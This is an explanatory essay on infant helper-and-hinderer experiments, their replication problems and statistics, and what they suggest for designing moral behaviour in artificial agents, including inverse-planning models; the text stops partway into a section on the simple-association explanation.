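# Infant social evaluation as a template for moral behaviour in artificial agents

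## What infant social evaluation is and why machine builders look at it

Infant social evaluation is a baby's liking or disliking of an individual based on how that individual treated someone else. Psychologists study it with short puppet shows. In the best-known show, from a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, a wooden climber with eyes fails to get up a hill, a "helper" pushes it up, and a "hinderer" pushes it down. Babies of six and ten months tended to reach for the helper afterwards. Some AI researchers have since proposed abilities of this kind as targets for machines. The 2007 finding is disputed because a replication by 37 laboratories found no preference for helpers. In their encyclopedia entry *Moral Development*, Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) class the infants' preferences as precursors to morality and note that scholars debate both what they mean and whether they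 replicate.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

"Babies know right from wrong" is a common summary of this research, and it runs together four abilities that can come apart.

Telling a helpful act from a harmful one is the least demanding of these abilities. A baby who responds differently to a push up the hill and a push down it can do this, though the baby may be responding only to the direction of movement. Preferring the helper also involves favouring one of the characters. Someone who judges that the hinderer did wrong is evaluating the act, whoever performs it, and can usually give a reason. Dahl and Srinivasan place this ability around the third birthday, when children judge that hitting is wrong, explain that it causes harm, and typically still call it wrong where no rule forbids it or adults have allowed it. Acting morally concerns the child's own conduct, which is mixed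 around the first birthday, when infants both help and hit others at increasing rates.

Infants' expectations about how others will act do not always match their preferences. Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022), in *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core*, review experiments in which infants preferred helpers but looked equally long at helping and hindering, as if they found the two equally likely. The pattern is reversed for fairness, where infants seem to expect equal shares within the first year, but most of the evidence that they prefer a fair distributor comes from the second. Among 16-month-olds with sufficient motor skills, those who more strongly expected others to help the needier party were also more likely to help people themselves. This correlation between expectation and conduct does not show that infants' preferences are moral judgments.

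Popular accounts tend to skip these steps. In *The Moral Life of Babies*, an essay for general readers, Bloom finds glimmers of moral thought, judgment and feeling in the first year of life and adds that "some sense of good and evil seems to be bred in the bone." An infant's reach towards a puppet is much weaker evidence than that claim requires.

### Hamlin's definition of a moral sense

Hamlin (2013), in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, defines a moral sense as a tendency to regard some acts and individuals as "right, good, and deserving of reward" and others as wrong, bad and fit for punishment. She then asks what cooperation among unrelated individuals requires. Cooperation brings large gains to everyone but sometimes demands a sacrifice, so a member who takes and never gives will prosper unless the others notice and respond. She lists three requirements:

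- moral goodness, a concern for others and a readiness to help them at some personal cost;
- moral evaluation, the ability to identify and dislike those who are unhelpful or likely to become so;
- moral retribution, a tendency to punish those who misbehave or to support their punishment.

Hamlin presents these as requirements of cooperative systems. *Origins of Moral Psychology*, an appendix to a lecture course, recasts them as requirements for having a moral sense. This is a different claim, because a creature could help others, dislike hinderers and welcome their punishment without thinking that anyone had done wrong. Hamlin mentions right and wrong in her definition, but the requirements she lists involve only liking, disliking and certain kinds of conduct. Most of the infant evidence is about those listed requirements.

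Her larger thesis is that part of the moral sense is innate. Woo and colleagues call the proposed innate part a "moral core", a set of basic abilities to understand and evaluate morally relevant acts, on which teaching and experience later build. The argument is that if young babies have an ability they could have learned only from experiences they have not yet had, learning from experience cannot be its only source. The weak premise is that babies lack those experiences. Woo and colleagues grant that six-month-olds have probably failed at their own goals and been helped or hindered, so they emphasise studies of three-month-olds. The lecture notes also include a warning from linguistics, where scholars have long used this form of argument. A 2002 review found no good supporting example, and the notes mention only one since. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, discusses a rival line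 of research on how far general-purpose learning could produce moral beliefs and values.

### How to question a baby who cannot speak

Researchers have to infer which puppet a baby thinks is nicer from where the baby looks and what it reaches for, because they can't ask it as they could a five-year-old.

In the hill paradigm, the experimenter repeats the helping and hindering scenes until the infant habituates (its interest drops off), which gives it ample time to take them in. An experimenter who does not know which character did what then places both within reach and records which one the infant touches first. An experimenter who did know might steer the baby with a slight lean or glance. Three-month-olds cannot yet reach for objects, so researchers show them the two characters and record which one they look at longer.

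Researchers also use looking time in the violation-of-expectation method, which treats longer looking at an event as a sign that the infant did not expect it. In one such study, 15-month-olds watched someone divide four crackers between two recipients and looked longer after a three-to-one split than after an even one. In the hill studies, ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer than when it approached the helper, which suggests that they expected the climber to prefer the helper, as they themselves did.

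Researchers interpret longer looking as liking in one design and as surprise in another. The design has to justify the interpretation, and it cannot always do so. Woo and colleagues call looking and reaching ambiguous because they could reflect social evaluation or something else, such as curiosity. Control conditions narrow the possible explanations. In one control, puppets performed the same actions towards a mechanical claw instead of another puppet. Infants showed no preference between these puppets, so the movements alone probably did not produce infants' preference in the original experiment.

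Samples are small for practical reasons. Families come to the laboratory one at a time, the baby must be close to the target age, and a manual-choice study may get only one data point per visit. Many visits yield no usable data because the baby cries, falls asleep, turns away during the show, or grabs both puppets or neither, or because a parent interferes or the experimenter makes a mistake. Researchers leave these infants out of the analysis. In Woo and colleagues' chart of recent experiments on infants and toddlers, the scale for sample size runs from 25 to 100 children.

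If 16 infants each choose once at random, 12 or more will pick the helper about 4% of the time, so a laboratory that sees 12 has a result worth reporting. Now suppose that two in three infants really favour the helper, close to the share that a 2018 meta-analysis found for helpful and fair characters generally. A study of 16 will then reach 12 only about one time in three. Two careful laboratories can therefore easily disagree, and if journals favour positive results, the published average will overstate the preference. Exclusions can also introduce error, because someone must decide whether a baby was too fussy to count. That decision is safe only if the person making it either does not know what the baby chose or follows a rule fixed beforehand.

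### Agents, rewards and language models

Psychologists call a puppet an agent when it seems to have goals. Engineers use the word more loosely, for any program that takes in observations and selects actions. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, a 2023 study from Google DeepMind and Yale, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues use agents that move around a two-dimensional world of fruit trees and shrubs. Each agent's view covers nine cells ahead, one behind and five to each side.

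A reward is a number that an agent receives when certain events occur, such as eating a piece of fruit, and the reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, and a training procedure adjusts the agent's internal settings to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Designers can give an agent an other-regarding preference by adding a term to its reward function that depends on what another agent receives. In the fruit world, a tall agent can pick from trees and a short one cannot, so a tall agent with this preference can gain reward by fetching fruit for its neighbour. The added term does not show whether the agent cares in the way a person does.

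An agent's behaviour also depends on what its reward function omits. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) warn that agents may act immorally without knowing it, especially after training in environments that ignore moral concerns, such as violent video games. They labelled the morally significant situations in 25 text-based adventure games so that researchers could measure an agent's conduct separately from its score.

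Developers build a language model by training a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. They usually then train it further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning. Because the documents contain a great deal of moral argument, the model can say that hitting is wrong, as a three-year-old would, and give reasons, before anyone has checked how it behaves when it has something to gain. A baby, by contrast, seems to have preferences before it has reasons.

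### Turing's child machine, and rules against learning

The idea of raising a machine like a child is as old as artificial intelligence research. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write the program directly, and suggested simulating a child's mind and educating it instead. He held that an adult mind comes from its initial state, its education and its other experience, so a builder could divide the work into writing a child program and teaching it. The builder would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. This process resembles evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

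Turing's teaching method anticipates reinforcement learning. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He noted that these definitions do not require the machine to have feelings. He also saw that a pupil that receives only rewards and punishments can learn no more than those signals carry, so the teacher needs a language as well. He added that the teacher will often know little about what goes on inside the pupil.

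Turing was writing about intelligence and left moral education aside. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because a simple mechanism would be easy to program. Woo and colleagues, however, conclude that infants are "far from morally blank slates." If they are right, a machine that starts as an empty notebook would lack some of the moral capacities that infants have.

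Half a century later, researchers took up the question again under the name of machine ethics. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes a field that seeks to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Its immediate aim was only to create artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents, whatever one thinks about machine minds. Allen, Wallach and Smit wanted developmental psychologists to join the discussion, and observed that philosophers had not usually worried about how moral behaviour develops.

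Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, sets out the main choice of method, between top-down and bottom-up design. A top-down design starts from a written theory, such as utilitarianism or the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws for robots, and uses it to evaluate each possible action. But rules conflict and don't cover every situation, as Asimov's own stories repeatedly show. Turing had already conceded that no set of rules covers every case, using the example of a traffic light that shows red and green together. A bottom-up design lets the system learn and rewards it for praiseworthy behaviour. Wallach worries that learning and evolution are slow, and that nobody has said clearly what goal such a system should learn towards. He expected engineers to combine the two methods. Wallach and Allen (2009) later wrote a book on the subject,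 *Moral machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, whose subtitle still describes the task as teaching.

Child development attracts machine builders because it seems to answer both of Wallach's worries about learning. Children become moral agents, so at least one route to moral agency exists, and its early stages might supply goals simple enough to specify.

### Three uses for the infant findings

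A builder can use the infant findings as a starting state, a milestone or a test, and each use relies on different evidence.

Using infants' abilities as a starting state means building them into the system before training begins. This approach requires the most evidence from psychology, because babies must really have the abilities, the abilities must not come from ordinary learning, and someone must understand how they work in enough detail to program them. If babies acquire their preferences through general-purpose learning, builders would need to copy the learner and its surroundings instead.

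If infant social evaluation is treated as a milestone, a machine can start from any state, but its training should reach the infant's abilities on the way to richer ones. Wallach suggests a similar approach, with the developmental theories of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg as models for a machine's moral education. The infant studies offer an earlier and more detailed sequence. In one experiment, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that tried and failed to help over one that tried and failed to hinder, but five-month-olds did not. Using such a sequence as a milestone requires a reliable order and some reason to think that a machine benefits from following it. Language models give cause for doubt, since they learn adult vocabulary first.

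An infant task can test a machine without assuming anything about how the machine acquired its abilities. Mao and colleagues favour this approach because modern AI systems are hard to interpret even with full access to their inner workings, so in practice researchers have to rely on behaviour, as they do with infants and animals. They follow a 2022 framework by Weidinger and colleagues that breaks moral cognition into specific targets, such as whether an agent helps when it gets no reward for helping. Such a task could be useful even if most babies failed it, although it would then not measure something babies can do. As with infants, a program might pick the helper because the helper moved in the same direction as the climber, so the machine version needs a control equivalent to the mechanical claw.

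## The helper and hinderer experiments, 2007 to 2013

In 2003 Kuhlmeier, Wynn and Bloom showed 12-month-olds one character that helped a climber up a hill and another that hindered it, and found that the infants expected the climber to approach the helper afterwards. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom adapted the scene to test whether infants would themselves choose the helper or the hinderer, though they had not interacted with either.

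### The 2007 show, step by step

Hamlin (2015) describes the show in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*. The climber was a red wooden circle with large plastic eyes, and the researchers fixed its pupils so that it seemed to gaze uphill the whole time. It moved easily up a shallow slope to a landing, wiggled there, and then tried a steeper slope. It got a third of the way up on its first attempt and two thirds on its second, coming back down each time. It slowed as it rose and sped up as it fell, as a body struggling against gravity would, so that coming down looked like failure rather than a change of mind.

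On the climber's third attempt, either the helper or the hinderer intervened. The helper came in from below and bumped the climber up twice, to the top, where the climber bounced for several seconds as though pleased. The hinderer came in from above and bumped the climber down twice, and it rolled end over end to the bottom. One of the two was usually a blue square and the other a yellow triangle. The researchers swapped the roles between infants so that a fondness for blue or for squares could not produce an overall preference for the helper.

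Each infant watched the two scenes in alternation until it habituated. When the same researchers reused the show in 2010, they timed how long the infant kept looking once the helper or hinderer had left the stage. They ended the trials when the total looking time for three successive trials fell below half the total for the first three, or after 14 trials. The infant then chose between the two characters.

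The researchers tested 12 six-month-olds and 16 ten-month-olds. HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* reported that all of the younger infants and 14 of the older ones reached for the helper. If babies reached at random, 12 out of 12 would happen once in 4,096 experiments, and 14 or more out of 16 about once in 480, so chance is a poor explanation of these two results taken alone. The results may still exaggerate the preference, because a group of 12 would be unanimous about 7% of the time even if only four in five six-month-olds really favoured the helper.

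Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that their findings support the view that the capacity for social evaluation is "universal and unlearned". They also argued, in a passage that Goldman quotes in *Origins of Morality, Puppet Show Style*, that the infants' choices share one crucial component with genuine moral judgments, because the infants had no history with any of the characters and nothing to gain from favouring one. The design supports this claim, since the infants only watched the characters push another character up or down a hill. But a study of 28 infants by one research group cannot show that the capacity is universal, and six-month-olds could have learned it since birth.

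### The comparisons and what they exclude

A baby who picks the helper over the hinderer may like the helper, dislike the hinderer, or both. To find out which, the researchers paired each with a neutral character. *Social Evaluations of 7- and 8-Month-Old Infants* (Kasperbauer, 2012) describes this character as moving up and down the hill without interacting with anyone. Infants at both ages chose the helper over the neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer, so neither liking the helper nor disliking the hinderer alone explains the whole effect.

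Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2010), in *Three-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations*, note that the infants were almost unanimous in both comparisons. This doesn't show whether liking or dislike was stronger, because each baby makes a single choice, so a mild liking and an intense dislike both count as one reach.

Another comparison tested whether infants simply like upward movement. The researchers replaced the climber with a red circle that had no eyes and never moved by itself. One character pushed it smoothly up the hill and another pushed it smoothly down. Infants of both ages chose the two characters equally often, so the direction of the push alone did not produce a preference.

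However, this control removed the circle's gaze, attempts, setbacks and bounce at the top all at once. Hamlin and her co-authors later said that it cannot show which social cue the infants need. Critics cared most about the bounce. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) proposed that babies reached for the helper because they associated it with an enjoyable event.

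### Whom the climber should approach

The 2007 study also used looking times to test what infants expected of the climber. The climber, now away from the hill, moved towards either the helper or the hinderer. The ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer. The six-month-olds looked equally long in both cases, although all of them had reached for the helper.

The researchers think a six-month-old has a preference between the helper and the hinderer but does not yet expect the climber to have one. That expectation requires more of the baby, who must understand that the climber also judges what happened. An artificial agent could likewise prefer some agents to others without modelling what those agents prefer.

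Kasperbauer, in a master's thesis at Texas A&M University, tried to find out when the change happens by running both tests on infants of seven and eight months. Neither age group looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer. He took this to mean that the expectation develops at around nine or ten months, but cautioned that infants may have the social knowledge even when a looking test does not detect it. In the choice test, the seven-month-olds preferred the helper and the eight-month-olds had no clear preference, which he could not easily explain. Chance variation between small groups, or some detail of the procedure, is a more likely explanation than development, since there is no obvious reason for an ability present at six and seven months to vanish at eight and return at ten.

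### Three-month-olds

Before using looking time to measure three-month-olds' preferences, Hamlin and colleagues checked the 2007 videotapes to see whether six-month-olds had looked longer at the character they then reached for. All 11 infants with usable recordings had reached for the helper, and 10 of them had first looked longer at it than at the hinderer. This gives some support for treating a longer look as a preference, but the check included no infants who chose the hinderer. People also tend to look at what they are about to grab, so the longer looks may partly reflect preparation to reach, which would not apply to three-month-olds.

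In the first experiment, 12 infants saw the climber and 12 saw the eyeless circle. An experimenter who did not know the characters' roles then held both characters about 50 centimetres from the baby's face for 30 seconds. Infants who had seen the climber looked at the helper for an average of 13.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.2, and 10 of the 12 looked longer at the helper. Infants who had seen the eyeless circle showed no reliable difference, and only 5 of the 12 looked longer at the character that had pushed upward. The researchers excluded 16 of the 40 infants they tested, eight for fussiness and eight for procedural errors.

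The second experiment added a neutral character that followed the path of the helper or hinderer without touching the climber. Twelve infants compared it with the hinderer, looking at the neutral character for 12.3 seconds and the hinderer for 2.9. Twelve others compared it with the helper and looked at both for about the same time, 8.2 seconds for the helper and 8.6 for the neutral character. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that three-month-olds have a negativity bias, meaning that they avoid those who hinder but are not yet drawn to those who help.

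The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. With 12 infants, a modest liking for the helper could easily go undetected. The looking times differed reliably between the two comparisons, but the counts of individual infants (10 of 12 against 6 of 12) did not. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring*, a review comparing humans with other species, uses a criterion by which an infant that avoids the antisocial character without favouring the prosocial one is not yet engaged in social evaluation. If the negativity bias is real, a builder reproducing the earliest form of the ability would give an agent an aversion to hinderers but no attraction to helpers.

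The result is also surprising because, as discussed in the 2010 paper, some studies suggest that three-month-olds can understand another's goal only if they have performed the same kind of action. Infants that age have never climbed or crawled, so on that evidence they should not have understood that the climber wanted to get up the hill. Either they can work out such goals without the experience, or something else in the show held their gaze.

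### A box and a ball

The physical details of any single scene might explain the result, so *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others* (Hamlin and Wynn, 2011) tried the same comparison in two new scenes.

In the first, an animal puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside. One puppet opens the lid, and another jumps on it and slams it shut. Kasperbauer reports that 25 of 34 infants chose the helper (13 of the 18 five-month-olds and 12 of the 16 nine-month-olds). If infants reached at random, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1% of the time. Neither age group alone would pass the usual 5% threshold on the same test, so the statistical evidence depends on combining them.

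In the box scene, as in the hill scene, the helper's action raises something and the hinderer's action pushes it down, so infants might prefer the upward motion rather than the helping. The control condition tests this by replacing the struggling puppet with a mechanical claw. The preference for the puppet that opened the lid disappeared, and 23 of 34 infants chose the one that slammed it, a reversal just short of statistical significance. This shows that infants have no general preference for puppets that open lids, and they may even prefer the one that slams the lid when nobody is trying to get into the box.

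The ball scene has no upward or downward movement that could confound the result. A puppet loses control of its ball, and either a puppet in a coloured T-shirt gives it back or a puppet in a different shirt takes it away. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that gave the ball back, and three-month-olds looked longer at that puppet. Neither preference appeared when a claw, rather than a puppet, had lost the ball.

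Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, doubt that scenes of this kind are about help. Infants seem to treat handing something over as friendly whether or not the recipient wanted it, so a baby could favour the giver without noticing that the puppet wanted the ball. The box scene is therefore the better test of whether infants connect a character's act to someone else's unfulfilled goal, but it is also the one in which not all infants showed the preference.

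### Help and harm that fail

In all of these scenes, the character that means well also brings about the good result, so a baby might be responding to either the intention or the result. *Failed attempts to help and harm* (Hamlin, 2013) separated the two by returning to the box and reversing the endings. One puppet tries to help open the box, but it stays shut. Another tries to keep the box shut, but the puppet trying to open it succeeds anyway. An infant that judged by results should prefer the would-be hinderer, because its scene ends with an open box.

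Only the eight-month-olds preferred the failed helper. The five-month-olds showed no preference, even though they could have chosen based on the outcomes. From this and similar results, Woo and colleagues conclude that babies do not start out preferring good outcomes and only later come to prefer good intentions. Until about eight months, infants seem unable to choose when intention and outcome conflict.

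Later experiments found a similar pattern with other kinds of action. Ten-month-olds, but not six-month-olds, preferred a character that deliberately tried to prevent harm over one that prevented it by accident. Nine-month-olds watched two characters carry goods towards recipients at the top of two steep hills. Neither character reached the top, so the recipients got nothing, but the infants still preferred the one that had tried to divide the goods equally.

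The failed-attempts finding is odd because many studies had suggested that young children find it especially hard to consider intentions when they judge an act. If eight-month-olds can do it, older children may struggle because researchers' questions require them to follow a story and put a judgment into words. But the babies may also be doing something simpler than judging intentions. A puppet heaving at a lid moves differently from one pressing down on it, and an infant could prefer one kind of movement without understanding what the puppet was trying to do.

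### The moral core hypothesis

Woo and colleagues use these experiments to argue that morality rests on a moral core. The idea extends core knowledge, an older theory in developmental psychology. According to that theory, humans are born with basic systems for reasoning about a few domains, such as objects, number, space and agents, and these systems make later learning fast. The moral core would be another such system.

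Woo and colleagues doubt that teaching and reflection could build a moral sense from nothing, because very young infants are unlikely to absorb moral norms or work them out. Hamlin had made a stronger claim in her 2013 review, arguing that the moral core stays essentially intact for life and constrains how later experience shapes a person's morality.

Adults look after babies, but a baby might still benefit from being able to tell who is likely to help. Woo and colleagues argue that human infants depend on many people for food, shelter and teaching, and that in many societies these include people other than the parents. This makes it plausible that such an ability evolved, but it is not evidence that it did.

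The variety of acts to which infants respond is the stronger part of their case. Ten-month-olds who saw one shape ram another, and a third make similar movements at empty space, reached for the third. Six-month-olds reached for a bystander that had moved between an attacker and its victim rather than one that had moved elsewhere. Neither scene physically resembles a push up a hill, which makes it harder to find one feature of movement that explains the infants' choices in all of them.

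Fairness fits the hypothesis less well, because infants' expectations about it appear before their preferences, whereas for help the preferences come first. Woo and colleagues suggest that the moral core may be structured differently for the two. That could be true, but a hypothesis that allows either order does not predict which one a new kind of act would produce. They also say that the hypothesis requires infants' preferences to be robust. This became harder to show when *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reported that 49.34% of infants across the 37 laboratories chose the helper.

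### What a machine would have to do

To behave as the infants did in the experiments of 2007 to 2013, an artificial agent would have to take as input a few coloured shapes changing position over time and favour one of them by the end.

An artificial agent watching the climber would have to recognise a goal that it had never seen anyone achieve. Before the helper arrives the climber has only failed, so the agent must infer the goal from the climber's repeated attempts, its slowing on the way up and the direction of its eyes. Whether the agent counts an act as help depends on the goal it infers. In an experiment that Woo and colleagues describe, a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy in it, and the toy then moves to a different box. Eight-month-olds, who tend to think that the puppet wants to open that particular box, preferred a character that opened the original box. Fifteen-month-olds,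 who tend to see that the puppet wants the toy, preferred a character that opened the new box.

The agent would also have to relate the second character's act to that goal. According to Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues, an observer of the box scene must work out that the puppet wants the toy, that opening the lid is the way to get it, that the puppet cannot easily do so, and that the newcomer's action changes this. The observer must also rule out other explanations, such as that the newcomer just likes open boxes. In their analysis of the adult concept of helping, the utility of an action is its reward minus its cost to the person who performs it. To help someone is to act with the aim of raising the utility of that person's action, by lowering its cost or increasing its reward.

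Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest two concepts of helping that infants might use, both simpler than the adult one. An infant might see helping as making another's goal possible, without calculating costs and rewards. Or it might see two characters acting together towards one goal and notice whether they do so efficiently, without attributing to the helper any goal about the climber's goal. A builder could program any of the three concepts, and all of them could pick out the helper on the hill, but they should give different results in other cases. For instance, making an easy task slightly easier is help on the adult concept, but not if helping means making a goal possible, because the goal was possible already.

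An agent could recognise help without preferring the helper. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues stress that identifying an action's goal and evaluating the action as good or bad are separate operations, and that an infant's reach depends on both. A baby who shows no preference may have failed to understand the scene, or may have understood it and not cared. A programmer can separate the two operations, so one component could label every push correctly without changing the agent's later choices. To match the infants, the agent would need to store a value for each character, revise it after watching how that character treated someone else, and let it influence a later choice that doesn't involve the climber.

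The builder would then have to decide what the stored value represents. The helper in the show never helped the baby, so researchers who interpret the reach as social preference assume that the baby thinks the helper is helpful in general. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues find no clear reason why the baby should think this, and cite several studies in which infants did not expect a character to treat a newcomer as it had treated its first partner. An agent that records only that the square helped the circle can predict that the square will help the circle again, but it has a reason to choose the square as its own partner only if it also infers that the square would help others.

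## Two explanations of the infants' choices: inferred goals or simple association

Infants who reach for the helper may have worked out what the climber wanted and which character was trying to bring it about, or they may only have noticed that one character was there when something pleasant happened. A machine could be built to work either way. A goal-inference machine infers each character's goal and favours characters that try to help. An association machine stores a value for each character and raises or lowers it according to the events that accompany that character. Both would choose the helper in the 2007 hill show, so researchers had to design other scenes to tell the explanations apart.

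### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals by asking which goals would make its actions sensible. Earlier work had applied it to goals such as reaching an object. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended it to helping and hindering.

Their method begins with a program that plans forwards. The programmer lists a small world's possible states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, and the rewards and penalties. Given a goal, the program calculates how much reward an agent can expect from each action over the long run. Ullman and colleagues assume that agents usually take the best action but sometimes make mistakes, so they make the probability of an action rise exponentially with its expected reward.

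An observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its actions. For each goal the agent might have, the observer multiplies the probability of the actions under that goal by how plausible the goal seemed beforehand, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

A social agent's reward is a multiple of the reward the other agent can expect, minus a penalty for the social agent's own action. A positive multiple makes it a helper and a negative multiple makes it a hinderer. The further the multiple is from zero, the larger the penalty the agent will accept for the same effect on the other.

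The definition doesn't specify any movement, so shoving someone towards a goal, clearing an obstacle from the path and stepping aside all count as help if they improve the outcome the other agent can expect. But the helper needs a model of what the other agent wants, and the observer has to represent that model too.

### A worked example

A reduced version of the hill scene shows how the calculation goes. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment.

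Suppose the observer already knows that the climber wants to reach the top. A second character can push the climber up, push it down or do nothing. The climber's gain is +4 from a push up, −4 from a push down and 0 if the character does nothing. Either push takes the character 1 unit of effort, and doing nothing takes none. The character's utility is w times the climber's gain, minus the character's effort, where w is +1 for a helper, −1 for a hinderer and 0 for a neutral character.

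For a helper, pushing up has a utility of 4 − 1 = 3, pushing down has −4 − 1 = −5, and doing nothing has 0. If the probability of each action is proportional to exp(utility), the weights are about 20.1, 0.007 and 1, so a helper pushes up about 95% of the time. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Character | Pushes up | Pushes down | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper (w = +1) | 95.2% | 0.03% | 4.7% |
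| Neutral (w = 0) | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Hinderer (w = −1) | 0.03% | 95.2% | 4.7% |

The observer starts by giving the three types equal probability. After one push up, the probability of "helper" is 95.2 divided by the sum of the first column, or about 82%. After a second, it is about 95%. Nearly all the remaining probability is on "neutral", because a neutral character sometimes pushes for no reason. If the character does nothing instead, the probability of "neutral" is about 86%.

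Greater effort makes the evidence stronger. If a push takes 3 units of effort instead of 1, a single push up raises the probability of "helper" to 94%, because a neutral character would hardly ever make that much effort.

The result also depends on who knows what the climber wants. If the pusher knows but the observer considers up and down equally likely, a push up leaves "helper" and "hinderer" at 41% each. The observer can tell that the pusher probably cares what happens to the climber, but not whether it wants to help or hinder. If the observer knows the goal but the pusher does not, the pusher expects its push to do the climber as much harm as good. A helper, a hinderer and a neutral character would then all behave alike, so the probability of each type stays at one in three after the push.

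The calculation produces only a probability. A builder would have to add a rule to get a preference for helpers from it, and could just as easily add a rule that favours hinderers.

### The test on adults

Ullman and colleagues compared their model with the judgments of 20 adults. They made 24 short animations of a maze with a flower and a tree, and half of them also had a boulder. A small agent headed for the flower or the tree, but about 40% of its moves failed. A large agent could push the boulder and the small agent. Participants watched each animation several times, stopping at four different points, and said each time whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small one.

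The competing model was cue-based and used ten measurements of the scene, such as the distance between the two agents and the change in the large agent's distance from the tree. Its weights came from a regression on the participants' average answers, which gave it an advantage. The inverse-planning model also had some advantage, because the researchers chose its parameter ranges partly for their good fit.

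Overall, the two models matched human judgments about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue-based model. The cue-based model was slightly better at picking out the flower or the tree, but worse on social goals. Its correlation with people's judgments was 0.67 for helping and 0.66 for hindering, compared with 0.86 and 0.81 for inverse planning. It could usually tell that the large agent had some social goal, but in many cases where people were confident which one it was, the model gave helping and hindering about equal probability.

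The cue-based model also transferred badly. When the researchers fitted it to the animations without a boulder and tested it on those with one, the correlation fell to 0.42. When they did the reverse, it fell to 0.36. This may be the paper's most useful result for people building artificial agents, because an agent will encounter forms of help that were not in its training.

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues point out that the participants had to choose from four answers, two of which were "help" and "hinder". The experiment therefore shows that adults can sort scenes as the model does, but not that they would have thought of helping without the suggestion. It also doesn't show how infants sort the scenes.

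### What the elephants knew

Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, used inverse planning to design a show for ten-month-olds in which both characters did the same thing. In all earlier infant experiments, helping and hindering had looked different.

A lion puppet appears behind a wall with two openings. A toy duck sits in front of one opening and a toy flower in front of the other. Four times, the lion looks at both toys, comes through and grasps one, always choosing the same toy even though the toys change places. Doors then block both openings, and the lion jumps up and down without getting over the wall. Next, two elephant puppets in different T-shirts take turns lifting a door. One always opens the door to the toy the lion used to take, and the other always opens the door to the other toy. Either way, the lion walks through and grasps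 the toy there.

Three groups of 30 infants saw the doors lifted in the same way, but the scenes beforehand differed. For one group, the elephants were on stage while the lion chose its toy, so they could know which toy it preferred. For another, the elephants were away until the doors went up. For the remaining group, the elephants were present but there was only one toy, so the lion's grasping it did not show a preference.

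Hamlin and colleagues worked out what share of infants each account predicts will choose the elephant that gave access to the familiar toy.

| Account | Preference shown, elephants watching | Preference shown, elephants away | Only one toy, elephants watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants track the lion's goal and the elephants' knowledge of it | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Infants track the goal and ignore what the elephants know | 75% | 75% | 50% |
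| Infants take any toy the lion has grasped as its goal | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Infants choose at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| What the infants did | 24 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The infants' choices follow the pattern in the top row. The researchers compared the accounts using Bayes factors, which are ratios of how probable the results are under each account. With the percentages above, the results were 187 times more probable under the top-row account than under the one that ignores knowledge, and 254 times more probable than under random choice.

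Those figures depend on the exact percentages, which the researchers obtained by treating the model's relative probability of "helper" as the share of infants who would choose that elephant. Inverse planning doesn't require that step, so they repeated the comparison with a looser test. Where an account predicted a preference, it now had to predict only that more than half of the infants would choose the favoured elephant. The advantage over random choice was still 117 to 1, but the advantage over the account that ignores knowledge fell to 5.8 to 1. Someone who initially thought those two accounts equally likely would end up about 85% confident that infants track what the elephants know. The evidence for this comes entirely from the 30 infants whose elephants had been away, because the two accounts make the same predictions for the other infants.

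Infants in that group also saw less of the elephants before the doors went up and may have found them harder to tell apart. This would not explain why infants who had seen the elephants throughout, but only one toy, also chose at random. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues raise the possibility that infants recognise unknowing help as help but have no preference for someone who helps by luck, and the counts cannot rule this out.

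The researchers checked whether the puppeteer had unintentionally performed one elephant's part more attractively. Someone who did not know the infants' group or choices watched recordings of the shows and guessed which elephant the puppeteer "wanted" the baby to pick. The guesses were unrelated to the infants' choices. The researchers excluded another 37 infants who began the study, 21 of them because they became fussy. They attributed the fussiness partly to the brightly coloured wall and the lion's sudden appearance from behind it.

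### The bump and the bounce

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, by Scarf and colleagues at the University of Otago in New Zealand, proposes the main rival account of the original hill show, in which two physical events might have driven the infants' choices. The climber collides with whichever character pushes it, and infants may dislike that. The climber also bounces at the top and rattles against the stage, and infants may enjoy that more than they dislike the collision. Only the helper is associated with the bounce.

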